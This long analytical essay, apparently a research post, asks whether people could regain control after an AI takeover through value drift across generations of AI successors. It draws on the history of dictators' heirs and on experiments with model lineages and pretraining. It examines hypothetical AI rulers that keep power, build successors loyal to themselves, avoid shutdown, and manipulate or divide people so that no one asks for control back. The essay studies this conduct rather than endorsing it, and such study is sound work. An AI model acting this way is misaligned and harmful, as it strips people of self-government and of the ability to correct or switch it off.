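All of this would be easier with AI systems of roughly human ability. People could contribute a larger share of the strength and labour, inspect more of what they received, and pose a more serious threat if their ally cheated. Hendrycks thinks an AI about as capable as a person might have reason to cooperate in the hope of later help, but a far more capable one would gain little from working with us. If the two factions in the earlier example became ten times as strong while humans stayed the same, human help could rescue the weaker faction only if its rival's lead was no more than about 2%. Superintelligent systems might also fight less often, because they could predict who would win and divide the spoils accordingly, and people might not survive the wars that did happen.

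People would have most to offer soon after a takeover, while the AI systems were still close to human ability and needed human labour. But by then, drift would have had little time to set those systems against one another. A takeover by several AI systems that already had conflicting goals would be the most favourable case for people, because they would not have to wait for drift to divide the systems.

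## When the heirs of dictators gave up power

A dictator who wants his regime to outlast him must leave it to an heir, and the heir may want something else. Several heirs have ended up returning power to the people they ruled. These cases are the best real-world evidence against the argument, because each dictator had strong reasons to choose a loyal successor and failed to get one.

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until his death in November 1975. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) recounts that Franco filled the country's institutions with hardliners, chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him, and boasted that everything was "tied up, and well tied". But Juan Carlos cared more about keeping the monarchy than about keeping Franco's state, and he thought the monarchy needed modern political institutions. In 1976 he made Adolfo Suárez prime minister. Suárez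 had risen through Franco's regime, although Franco had noticed his "dangerous" ambition. Suárez dismantled the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, wanted a humane socialism led by a revived Communist Party, within the country's existing borders. He never meant to give up power, but his reforms set off conflicts he couldn't manage, and by the end of 1991 the party had lost power and the country had broken up. The democracy that followed in Russia was short-lived.

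In Taiwan, the transition to democracy took two successions. Chiang Kai-shek's party, the Kuomintang, ruled under martial law from 1949. His son Chiang Ching-kuo, who had once run the secret police, let an opposition party form in 1986, ended martial law in 1987 and died six months later. His vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him, continued the reforms and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. Angry party veterans expelled Lee after his term ended.

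Value drift explains the outcomes under Juan Carlos and Lee better than the one under Gorbachev. Juan Carlos and Lee wanted things that the founders of their regimes had not. Gorbachev's aims also differed somewhat from Stalin's, but the party lost power because he misjudged the effects of his reforms. An AI could make a similar mistake, but humans would regain power only if they were in a position to take advantage of it.

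Other heirs have kept power. Islam Karimov led Uzbekistan from its independence in 1991 until he died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, did so instead, and two months later the political system was intact. In North Korea, power has passed from Kim Il Sung to his son and then to his grandson, and none of them has shared it.

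### Why succession is a weak point

The economist Bryan Caplan has made the best-known argument that succession is the greatest threat to totalitarian rule. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime fell because it lost a war, but the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. In extracts from the chapter published by Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state needs heirs who believe in it. While free countries exist, however, the state must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens those leaders' belief, or fall dangerously far behind.

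Caplan put the point more bluntly in a 2010 Econlib post, writing that the Soviet Union fell because "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" took over. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test that claim, but there is a plausible reason heirs might be milder than founders. One contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that a founder gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, leaving only gentler people to succeed him. North Korea may be different because a ruling family can choose and train an equally brutal heir.

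If this explanation is right, drift in human dictatorships has tended to favour the people being ruled. An AI ruler might also get rid of its most dangerous rivals. But it would not have to pick its successor from whoever remained, because it could build one or copy itself.

Caplan thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. He thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a world government would leave no free countries to weaken an heir's faith in the regime. A single AI that ruled the world and could copy its goals to its successors would combine both dangers.

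*AGI and lock-in* expresses more doubt that the deaths of rulers matter so much. It cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This finding is compatible with Caplan's view, because although most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, a regime that does survive its founder can still change direction under his heir.

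### How often heirs let go

Memorable cases are weak evidence of how often dictators' heirs return power. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and concluded that such deaths rarely create openings for change. It counts a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same rules for governing. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) describe continuity in much the same way, and give the example of Egypt, where Anwar Sadat was assassinated and Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, replaced him. In Iran, by contrast, a different autocracy replaced the Shah's regime in 1979.

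Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, which Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote to summarise their study, gives these figures:

| | After a death in office | After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Share of regime changes that led to democracy | 30% | 46% |
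| Coup during the year | 6% | 32% |

So a death in office led to democracy by the following year in about 4% of cases (13% × 30%), or roughly three of the 79, compared with about 26% after other exits. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's explanation, a coup or revolt is a sign that many people are already discontented. A leader who dies in office leaves behind an elite that chose to support him, and its members have good reason to agree quickly on a replacement who will protect their privileges.

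An AI that builds its own successor resembles a dictator who dies in office more than one overthrown in a revolt, because power passes among parties that already support the regime. If a rival AI displaced it, a coup would be a closer comparison. But democracy follows other exits more often than deaths in office in large part because of popular revolts, and AI successors would not need a popular revolt to compete with one another.

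The 4% figure probably understates slow drift. Five years after Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975, the Kuomintang still ruled Taiwan under martial law, so his death counts as a case in which the regime survived, even though his son later began to open up the system. Even if each succession had only an independent 4% chance of returning power to the people, restoration would be more likely than not after 17 successions, provided that nothing ended the process first.

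But long rule seems to make restoration less likely. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes that held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Democracy followed within a year in 48% of cases where the departing leader had ruled for less than twenty years, but in only 24% where he had ruled for longer. Among the longer-ruling leaders, the figure was 8% for those who were at least 65 and did not share power with a party or junta. This may be partly because only skilful autocrats last so long. But long-serving leaders also weaken institutions and civil society and sideline competent officials, which leaves less for a democracy to build on.

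Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes, especially after a long personal dictatorship. This may only be a return to normal, since such leaders usually become more repressive late in their rule. Still, it suggests that drift may make rulers kinder more often than it makes them give up power.

### Democracy by mistake

Treisman instead started with countries that had become more democratic and asked how it happened. He took 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, and dropped 46 that did not match any identifiable reform. For each of the remaining 270, he judged whether the rulers had made a mistake, meaning a choice with a worse expected outcome for them than another available choice. Mistakes probably contributed to democratisation in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on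 the definition. A second coder, who coded 14 of the episodes, agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes.

Most of these mistakes have little to do with value drift. Augusto Pinochet and Leopoldo Galtieri both wanted to keep their regimes in power but miscalculated. Pinochet called a referendum in Chile because he expected to win it, and Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought Britain would not fight.

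In 7% to 12% of cases, the dictator handed power to someone who undermined the regime, which is the mistake that most resembles value drift. Treisman notes that some of these heirs were reformers all along, others became reformers later, and others were just bad at defending the regime. An AI ruler could similarly misjudge its successor, which might hide its goals until it had power, develop different goals afterwards, or be less competent than it seemed.

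The 7% to 12% is a share of successful democratisations, not the chance that an heir will democratise. Treisman did not count the cases where rulers made the same mistakes and their regimes survived. In a separate article, he finds that reformist autocrats tend either to democratise or to lose power fairly quickly. A reformer therefore may not need long, but some reformers fail. An AI successor that wanted to restore human control could likewise lose power to colleagues or rivals that did not want to.

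Neither set of numbers can be applied to AI. Three cases out of 79 are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the deaths were a random sample of a larger population, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 11%. The cases are also not fully independent, since Gorbachev's decisions affected regimes across Eastern Europe. More importantly, every ruler and heir was human. The cases are reasonable evidence that powerful founders can fail to pass on their aims, which counts against a high value of *k*, the chance that successors keep the first AI's goals. How much they should raise the estimated chance of restoration depends on whether the circumstances that helped people in Spain, the Soviet Union and Taiwan would exist under AI rule.

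### What the heirs had that AI successors might lack

Human heirs have the same basic psychology as the people they rule, and much of the same culture. They want respect, have friends and relatives who will live under whatever government comes next, and can imagine being powerless themselves. Their aims are already fairly close to ones that would lead them to return power, so a small change may be enough. Juan Carlos, for example, only had to conclude that a king would be safer in a democracy, which he could do without becoming a selfless democrat.

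Giving up power also left some of these heirs in good positions. Juan Carlos kept his throne, and Lee won a free election. An AI that restored human control would give people the means to switch it off, and it might have no comparable position afterward. People could promise to keep it running as an adviser, but that would only give it a reason to hand over control if it believed them. Whether AI successors would care about respect or a comfortable retirement depends on how their makers build them. Training on human writing might give them some of these motives.

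Ordinary people could also resist their rulers. Treisman found that historical accounts mention popular mobilisation before 75% to 84% of democratisations. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when long-serving dictators died in office, the elite usually agreed on using repression. They also found that senior figures had usually defected before protests or coups forced such dictators out.

*AGI and lock-in* separates rebellions that a regime's own supporters start or allow from rebellions that succeed despite their resistance. The first kind would end if loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and police. A large enough gap in power between the regime and the rebels would rule out the second kind. People could still withhold their labour for as long as the AI rulers needed it. An AI soldier might also refuse to fire on a crowd, but only if its goals or constraints led it to.

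These human successions were also easier because people already ran the country. Spain's judges, teachers and engineers kept working after Franco died, so Suárez had to change who gave the orders but didn't have to teach anyone how to govern. After a long period of AI rule, an AI successor willing to give up power might find no humans ready to take over.

Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in free societies were obviously richer and happier. Outside pressure can also change a settled policy quickly. *AGI and lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which had almost stopped using guns during its long isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

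If one AI ruled the whole world, there would be no such outsiders. If several AI systems shared it, they might influence each other, but it is hard to see why that would favour human self-rule. Soviet officials could see that freer countries worked better by standards both sides shared. An AI ruler would be unlikely to find a human-run society that did better than its own, unless it judged success by something like human freedom. Records of human history would survive as an outside example, but they would put no pressure on an AI, which could read them without wanting to follow that example.

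Finally, human founders die, so Franco could not dismiss Suárez in 1976. An AI could stay on to watch its successor and remove it at the first sign of disloyalty. But a founder who stays on can still lose control of his successor. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years, chose Kassym-Jomart Tokayev to replace him, and kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful figures linked to him. A more capable AI successor might outmanoeuvre its predecessor just as easily, but in Kazakhstan the power that Nazarbayev lost went to Tokayev and not to the protesters.

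## Successors trained on human data

Human heirs share a culture with the people they rule, which makes it easier for them to conclude that the people should rule themselves. AI successors could pick up some of that culture from human writing. Developers first train today's language models only to predict text, most of it written by people. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*, which developers then train further to make it helpful and safe. If AI rulers built their successors in the same way, each new system would start from what people have written, which might undo drift in the previous generation's goals.

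The influence of human writing on successors is the first of the two main exceptions to the opening argument, and it challenges step 5. But it would help people only if it was strong, if AI rulers kept exposing their successors to human writing, and if it led to values that would make a ruler give up power.

### Drift with a centre

Let *x*(*t*) be the distance between the goals of generation *t* and the values in the data, and let *a* be the fraction of that distance that each new round of training removes. Then

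*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*) *x*(*t*) + noise.

The noise stands for training errors and other accidents. In the random-walk model of undirected drift, *a* is zero and nothing brings the goals back.

How fast the distance shrinks depends heavily on the strength of the pull, *a*. Without noise, if *a* is 0.3, each generation keeps 70% of the distance, and about 3% remains after ten generations (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If *a* is 0.01, about 90% remains after ten generations (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The distance halves in about two generations with the stronger pull and in about 69 with the weaker one. If the rulers learned to lock in their goals after twenty generations, the stronger pull would already have brought those goals very close to the values in the data, while the weaker pull would have closed less than a fifth of the distance.

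With the noise put back, the goals keep varying around the centre with a standard deviation of *σ*/√(*a*(2 − *a*)), where *σ* is the typical size of the accidental change in one generation. The standard deviation is about 1.4*σ* when *a* is 0.3 and 7*σ* when *a* is 0.01.

A strong pull is good for people only if the values at the centre favour restoration. If they don't, the nearest goals that do might be 7*σ* away in one direction. With noise that follows a bell curve, the weak pull would in the long run leave about 16% of generations at least that far out, compared with about one in 3.5 million under the strong pull. Human data could therefore make restoration less likely than almost aimless drift would, by keeping successors close to human values that don't favour returning control.

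### Why pretraining might exert a pull

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that language models spring back towards their pretraining, a tendency they call *elasticity*, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor, because compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. They derive that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier set of data worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the size of that set. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the safety data to a weak spring joined to it end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further.

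They also tested the idea on small models. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models settling near their pretrained behaviour. In further tests, the rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

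This is reasonable evidence of a pull, but the second round of training pushed the models towards unsafe answers, so they were not simply returning on their own. Extra safety training made the fall steeper, which is stronger evidence. Ji and colleagues did not test the effect throughout a model's training, and their proof assumes a particular data distribution.

This pull also weakens any goals developers add after pretraining, good or bad. Safety training may therefore wear off, which is a problem for developers. But an AI ruler's attempts to train its own goals into a successor might wear off too, which could benefit the people living under its rule.

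### How traits pass down a lineage

A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each produces training data or weights for the next. The most direct evidence about *a* would come from tracking a value through a lineage whose members all started from the same human data. Nobody has done this at the scale of a leading AI model, but several smaller experiments come close.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the owl when asked about animals. Each copy then continued 30,000 sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained words. For each lineage, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, used that copy to generate numbers for the next, and so on. Only the first model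 in each lineage was trained on text about owls, so the later ones could acquire the preference only through *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it.

The first models mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals. Their immediate successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so restarting from it brought behaviour most of the way back to the original model's.

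The return was much slower than the first step suggests. If every generation had kept 55.6% of the trait, only 0.3% would have remained after ten. Over the last nine steps, the loss averaged about 10% a generation and tended to shrink in later generations. A constant *a* does not fit this pattern. The first step was also the only one in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

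The trait faded even more slowly inside the models. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with owls. The tenth generation still showed about 58% of the movement found in the first models. The movement shrank by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that pattern continued, 45% would remain after a hundred generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at some lower level.

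A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions that the models had trained with, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the internal trace remained. They then took the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's internal activity at high strength. The original then mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the standing instructions. An AI successor might similarly appear to have lost its predecessor's goals but still act on them in some circumstances.

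A fondness for owls is very different from a desire to rule the world. Vo and colleagues also picked two of their three lineages because the first models produced many usable number sequences. In another lineage, whose first model mostly answered in words, the filter removed nearly all the training data and the trait disappeared. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the pull was towards the behaviour of a finished assistant, not directly towards the values in human writing.

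Successors would probably learn from ordinary text as well as numbers, and text may carry traits much better. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. They started each generation from the original model and trained it on its predecessor's writing. The traits usually faded or stayed about the same, and with enough training examples one trait lasted for at least twenty generations. In such a case *a* is close to zero despite the restarts, because each new model can learn the trait again from its predecessor's text.

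Traits seldom grew stronger in these lineages. Only 12 of the 270 runs in which models trained on documents showed clear growth, and the writing usually got worse as the trait grew. In one case, the output ended up almost entirely emojis. When each model instead kept its predecessor's weights and trained to prefer that predecessor's answers to the original model's, traits often grew from one generation to the next, sometimes to an extreme, while the writing stayed fairly coherent. Here *a* is in effect negative, because each generation moves further from the starting point. When Roe and colleagues made each generation restart, the growth mostly vanished. They used small data sets, asked only 12 questions about each trait and relied on another language model to score the answers, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

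Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compares restarting with inheriting weights in more detail, but for facts and not values. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained lineages of a very small language model on text about where they lived. In one version, 30% of each generation's text stated the current facts, standing in for fresh human writing, and the preceding model wrote the other 70%. Le averaged the results over the sixth to tenth generations:

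| | Correct, if nobody moves | Correct, if 40% move each generation | Outdated answers, if 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation restarts from the pretrained weights | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Each generation inherits its predecessor's weights | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Each generation restarts and sees only fresh text | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

The models that inherited weights retained more facts of every kind, including outdated ones. If goals behave like these facts, successors that inherit weights would keep more of the first AI's goals, and successors that restart would lose them sooner. This is only an analogy, since goals are different from facts such as addresses.

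In another of Le's experiments, lineages trained partly on recent scientific abstracts gradually became worse at predicting rare words. Those that restarted each generation from the pretrained weights levelled off, while those that inherited weights kept getting worse. Restarting gave each generation back whatever the pretrained weights contained. The hope for people is that those weights would contain some respect for human self-rule.

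### Which values lie at the centre

Human writing expresses many different values, so models trained on different selections of it may learn different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Each was built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma leaned more towards words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

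Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models on which the reward models were built. They also trained new reward models on the same human preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with this training and largely closed with about 100,000 or more comparisons. But with a third family, Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Those researchers had used a training method that may preserve more of the original model.

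These results support the idea that pretraining has lasting effects, though they do not test elasticity directly. They also suggest that lineages with different pretraining data would have different centres. Christian and colleagues measured reactions to single words, which do not show how a model would act on a value such as freedom or love. An AI ruler that valued freedom might value its own freedom rather than people's, and one that valued love might look after people kindly but never let them decide anything.

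Training on human data does not even guarantee that a model will have values that many humans hold. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 language models, 150,000 times each, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both on ten scales measuring the importance of things such as power, tradition and kindness. On average, the closed commercial models they profiled were 87% further from the human average than people typically are from one another. For the open models, the figure was 43%, although a few were closer to the human average than a typical person is. Nine of the twelve closed models most resembled the rarest of five human types, which makes up about a tenth of the people surveyed and scores high on excitement, power and independence.

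Most of these models had received a lot of training after pretraining, so the results do not tell us where human writing alone would lead. Zhang and colleagues found that such training moves different model families in different directions, and that values shift from one release to the next. The people who write most of the text on the internet are not a fair sample of humanity either. Still, anyone who expects successors to have ordinary human values because they learned from human text should be less confident after seeing these results. (Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a system would use power.)

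The centre can move if someone changes the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and varied only what the text said about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself instead of to the developers' goals. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

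| What the training text said about AI | Topics that the added documents covered | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is not good evidence that ordinary human writing makes AI seek power. The fall to 9% is more impressive, because a small addition to the data greatly changed the models' choices, even on topics the addition did not cover. Much of the difference survived later training. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose data included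 text about well-behaved AI. These were fairly small models answering simple questions, and Tice and colleagues caution that the answers measure inclinations, not what a system would actually do.

If the result holds for larger models, people could improve the centre by filling the training data with good examples before they lose control. The first AI could then inherit a useful influence that it had not chosen. But after a takeover, the AI would choose what to add to the data.

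### Whether AI rulers would keep using human data

We have no direct evidence about what an AI in power would train its successors on, so we can only reason from its interests. It would have some good reasons to use human writing, which already exists and contains most of what humans know. An AI of roughly human ability might not be able to replace it for a long time. The AI might also have a base model left over from human rule. Restarting from that model would take less compute than pretraining a new one, and would preserve the influence of human data on successors' values even if no one wrote anything new.

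Training only on AI text can also shrink a model's vocabulary. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later generation on its predecessor's output. In twelve generations, the training text lost four-fifths of its rarer words. With 10% fresh text from the book in each generation, it kept about half of them, and with 30% it kept three-quarters. An AI ruler could use human writing to limit this loss without caring about the values that writing expresses.

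But an AI could learn from experiments, cameras, scientific instruments and tasks whose answers it can check, instead of from human data. As its science advanced, human textbooks would become less useful, much as medieval medical books are of little use to doctors now. The AI might keep old human writing in an archive but drop it from the training data because it was out of date.

If the first AI wanted its successors to share its goals, it would also have a reason to weaken the pull of human data on their values. It could build them from existing weights instead of training from scratch, or filter the data. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI by filtering out about 9% of their pretraining documents, and average performance on general tests hardly changed. Removing every favourable reference to self-government would be harder, because the idea appears throughout history, law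 and fiction. But the AI would not need to remove them all if it could outweigh them with documents of its own.

So *a* is partly the ruler's choice. The exception works best if the first AI does not understand the pull, does not care about it, or has no practical way to train without human data. Rivalry could put an AI in the third situation, because a hurried ruler might use the best data available and worry about its successor's goals later. But rivalry would also encourage the AIs to drop human data as soon as something else produced stronger systems.

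AI text could crowd out human writing even if nobody removed it. Roe and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both note that models increasingly learn from text by other models, though neither group estimates its share of the total. How growth in AI text would affect the pull toward human values depends on what happens to the older AI text. Suppose, for simplicity, that a successor's values match the average of the text it trains on, and that each AI writes as much text as the human archive contains. If trainers mix the archive with text from the latest AI only, each generation halves the distance to the human values, and about 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten generations.

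If they keep all the AI text, the first successor moves halfway back, but no later successor gets any closer. Each successor's writing has the average values of the text it learned from, so adding that writing to the data leaves the average unchanged. By the tenth successor, the human share of the data has fallen to about 9%, but the distance is still half what it was at the start. Keeping all past text prevented the loss of rare words in Le's experiment, but it would also preserve the values of the AI that took power.

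In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 1% of the data had a large effect, so the quantity of human text may matter less than what it contains about a successor's situation. A few thousand carefully chosen books could conceivably have a larger effect than a huge archive of unrelated text, such as shopping advice.

The centre could move too, because people living under AI rule would learn from AI. Le models people who can either find out a fact themselves, with some effort, or ask a language model. Those who ask then write down the model's answer, and their writing becomes training data, so text written by people can be a copy of text written by machines. This result comes from theory and simulation and concerns facts, but values could spread in the same way. After a few generations of AI rule, new human writing might mostly express what the rulers had taught people to think, leaving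 only writing from before the takeover as a fixed point to return to.

Copying also tends to lose rare material first, and some ways of choosing data make this worse. When Le kept only the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, the training text retained 5% of its rarer words after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. If ideas are lost in the same way as words, those uncommon in the human record would be most at risk, including the idea that a conqueror should voluntarily give everything back.

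### What human writing would teach a ruler

Human writing includes both Julius Caesar's account of conquering Gaul and constitutions meant to stop men like him. A base model must be able to predict both, so it has no single outlook. The outlook it adopts depends on the situation and the character that its instructions suggest. Tice and colleagues therefore define its starting tendencies as the range of behaviour it shows when playing a particular character.

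A successor to the first controlling AI would be playing a character something like a powerful ruler who has inherited a conquered people. Its behavior would depend on how human writing leads a model to predict such a ruler would act, which may be very different from what the average writer values. Kings, generals and party leaders in books mostly try to keep their power, and fictional AI systems often behave worse. If a successor followed these examples, training on human data would give it human-like values of the least helpful kind.

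People tend to write about kindness more than they practise it, and very few books recommend cruelty to the helpless. A system trained on this record might therefore become kinder than the people who produced it. This is a fairly good reason to expect training on human data to promote human-friendly values, at least compared with training on automated tasks alone.

Modern political writing also contains strong arguments for restoring human control: that governments need the consent of the people they govern, and that colonies have a right to independence even if the colonial power would govern them better. A successor that applied these arguments to its own position would conclude that it ought to step down. But it would also find many arguments for delay, since colonial governments regularly claimed that their subjects were not ready for independence. Human writers have seldom had to consider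 whether a much more intelligent species should submit to a less intelligent one, and people's treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent.

Training on human data therefore has a less reliable effect at each stage. It makes human-like values more likely, though the survey results suggest that it does not guarantee even these. Human-friendly values are plausible because so much writing approves of kindness. A successor will be willing to give up power only if it takes one strand of human thought more seriously than most human rulers have.

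### The first AI probably came from human data too

If leading AI systems continue to learn from human text, the AI that takes power will have learned from it too. Training on human data would then have failed once to produce an AI that respected human control. This should make us less optimistic about training successors on human data, though it doesn't prove that such training would fail again.

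Any takeover by an AI trained on human data ought to lower the estimated chance that training on human writing tends to produce AI systems that respect human control. To use invented numbers, suppose someone initially puts that chance at 50%. They think a takeover has a 10% chance of happening if such training does tend to produce respectful systems, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. After a takeover, their estimate should fall from 50% to about 17%.

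One reply is that the AI may have had a reasonably decent base model and become ruthless through long training on tasks that rewarded results. A successor built from the same base model would then start out more decent. But it would need skills of its own, so the rulers would probably train it on much the same tasks as the human developers used, for much the same reasons. It would stay more decent only if this later training were different or less thorough.

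A stronger reply is that the first AI might have been unusual. If people had built many AI systems from similar data, the one that seized power would probably have been among the most ambitious. Successors trained on the same data would tend to be closer to average in ambition, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. This is an advantage of training successors from scratch rather than starting from the first AI's weights.

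An average AI might still keep power it would never have seized. Many people who would not rob a bank would hesitate to return a fortune their grandparents had stolen, especially if the owners could then have them imprisoned. A successor would face a similar choice, since people who regained control could switch it off.

The exception justifies a higher estimate of the chance of restoration, but mainly in futures where rulers keep restarting from human data. In the earlier illustration, drift restored human control before lock-in or extinction about 5% of the time. If human data made restoration ten times as likely in each generation, that figure would rise to one in three. If there were only a one in five chance that rulers would keep training their successors this way, the overall figure would be about 10%. Better treatment of people would raise it further by making extinction less likely.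 Better treatment is also the benefit that human data seem most likely to bring, even if no successor ever steps down.

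## Successors that inherit constraints protecting humans

An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people might still refuse to kill them or break its promises to them. If it passed these limits on to its successors, people could be safe for a long time under AI rulers that did not care about them, and one of those rulers might even have to give power back to people. This possibility is the other main exception to the opening argument. Unlike the hope that human writing will shape successors' values, it does not require any AI to resemble people or to want what is good for them.

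### Goals and side constraints

The term *side constraint* comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). A side constraint limits an agent's actions and is not itself a goal to promote. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on rights* illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people by executing one. The sheriff would carry out the execution if his goal were to minimise the killing of innocent people, but would refuse under a side constraint against killing them, even though more would die.

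A paperclip AI banned from killing might want the iron ore under a village as much as any other paperclip AI, but it would have to get the ore without killing the villagers. It would not have to protect them from anyone else. An AI with the goal of human survival would try to protect people from its rivals and its own successors, but it would also have a reason to limit their freedom to risk their own lives.

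### What the constraint would have to require

A constraint might forbid AI systems from harming humans, require them to obey human law, or require them to return control when humans ask for it. Only the last amounts to restoring human control.

An AI that never harmed anyone could still keep every decision about the future for itself. A narrow ban on harm might also fail to protect people. If it covered only killing, the AI could buy up the farmland and let people go hungry, or discourage them from having children until nobody was left. A broader ban would rule this out, and the broadest would count the loss of self-government as a harm, so the AI would have to step down. But an AI that understood harm so broadly would probably not have taken power in the first place.

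How much a requirement that AI systems obey human law would protect people depends on who could change the law. If the law were frozen at the takeover, people might keep their houses and savings but could not pass new laws. If AI systems could vote or hold office, they might soon outnumber people and rewrite the law legally. People would regain control only if they alone could change the law and AI systems obeyed every change, including an order to give up power.

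An AI required to return control on request would still have a reason to prevent requests, which it could do by keeping people contented, badly informed or divided. The constraint would therefore have to limit manipulation too. It would also have to specify whose request counts, because power might go to whoever asked first if one person's request were enough, while requiring everyone to agree would probably mean that control was never returned.

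### The selection problem

An AI that took power from humans evidently had no constraint that stopped it. It is therefore less likely to have constraints protecting humans to pass on to its successors, especially those that people would most want it to have.

Imagine that half of the AI systems able to seize power have a certain constraint, and that a system without it has a one in five chance of seizing power. If the constraint halves that chance, a third of the systems that seize power will have it. If the constraint cuts the chance by 99%, only about 1% of them will. A ban on killing might be fairly common among AI rulers, because a takeover need not involve killing. A requirement to return control when asked would be very rare among them, because it would prevent nearly all takeovers by AIs that have it.

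The selection problem is weaker if people handed over power willingly. An AI that gradually took over the work of companies and governments might never have had to break its rules against violence, theft or lying, so it could still have those rules. Competition might already have removed some constraints, since customers would tend to prefer systems that got results. But this kind of takeover isn't evidence that the AI was willing to harm people.

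It is harder to see how an AI in this position could have a requirement to return control. If it would step down as soon as people asked, they could still replace it, so they would not have lost control in the sense used here. They would have lost it only if something prevented them from asking or made the request useless. In GideonF's scenarios, for example, people can switch off the AI systems that run their organisations but do not dare to, because their competitors would pull ahead. The AI would still have the constraint in such a world, but it could not help people until they solved the problem of competition.

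People might also give an AI power for a fixed term, such as to manage a war or an epidemic, on condition that it then gave the power back. Human rulers have sometimes kept to such terms. For about three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and these dictators generally stepped down on time, though Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. If people could not cancel an AI's mandate early, they would lose control until it ended, but the AI would be constrained from the start to return control to them.

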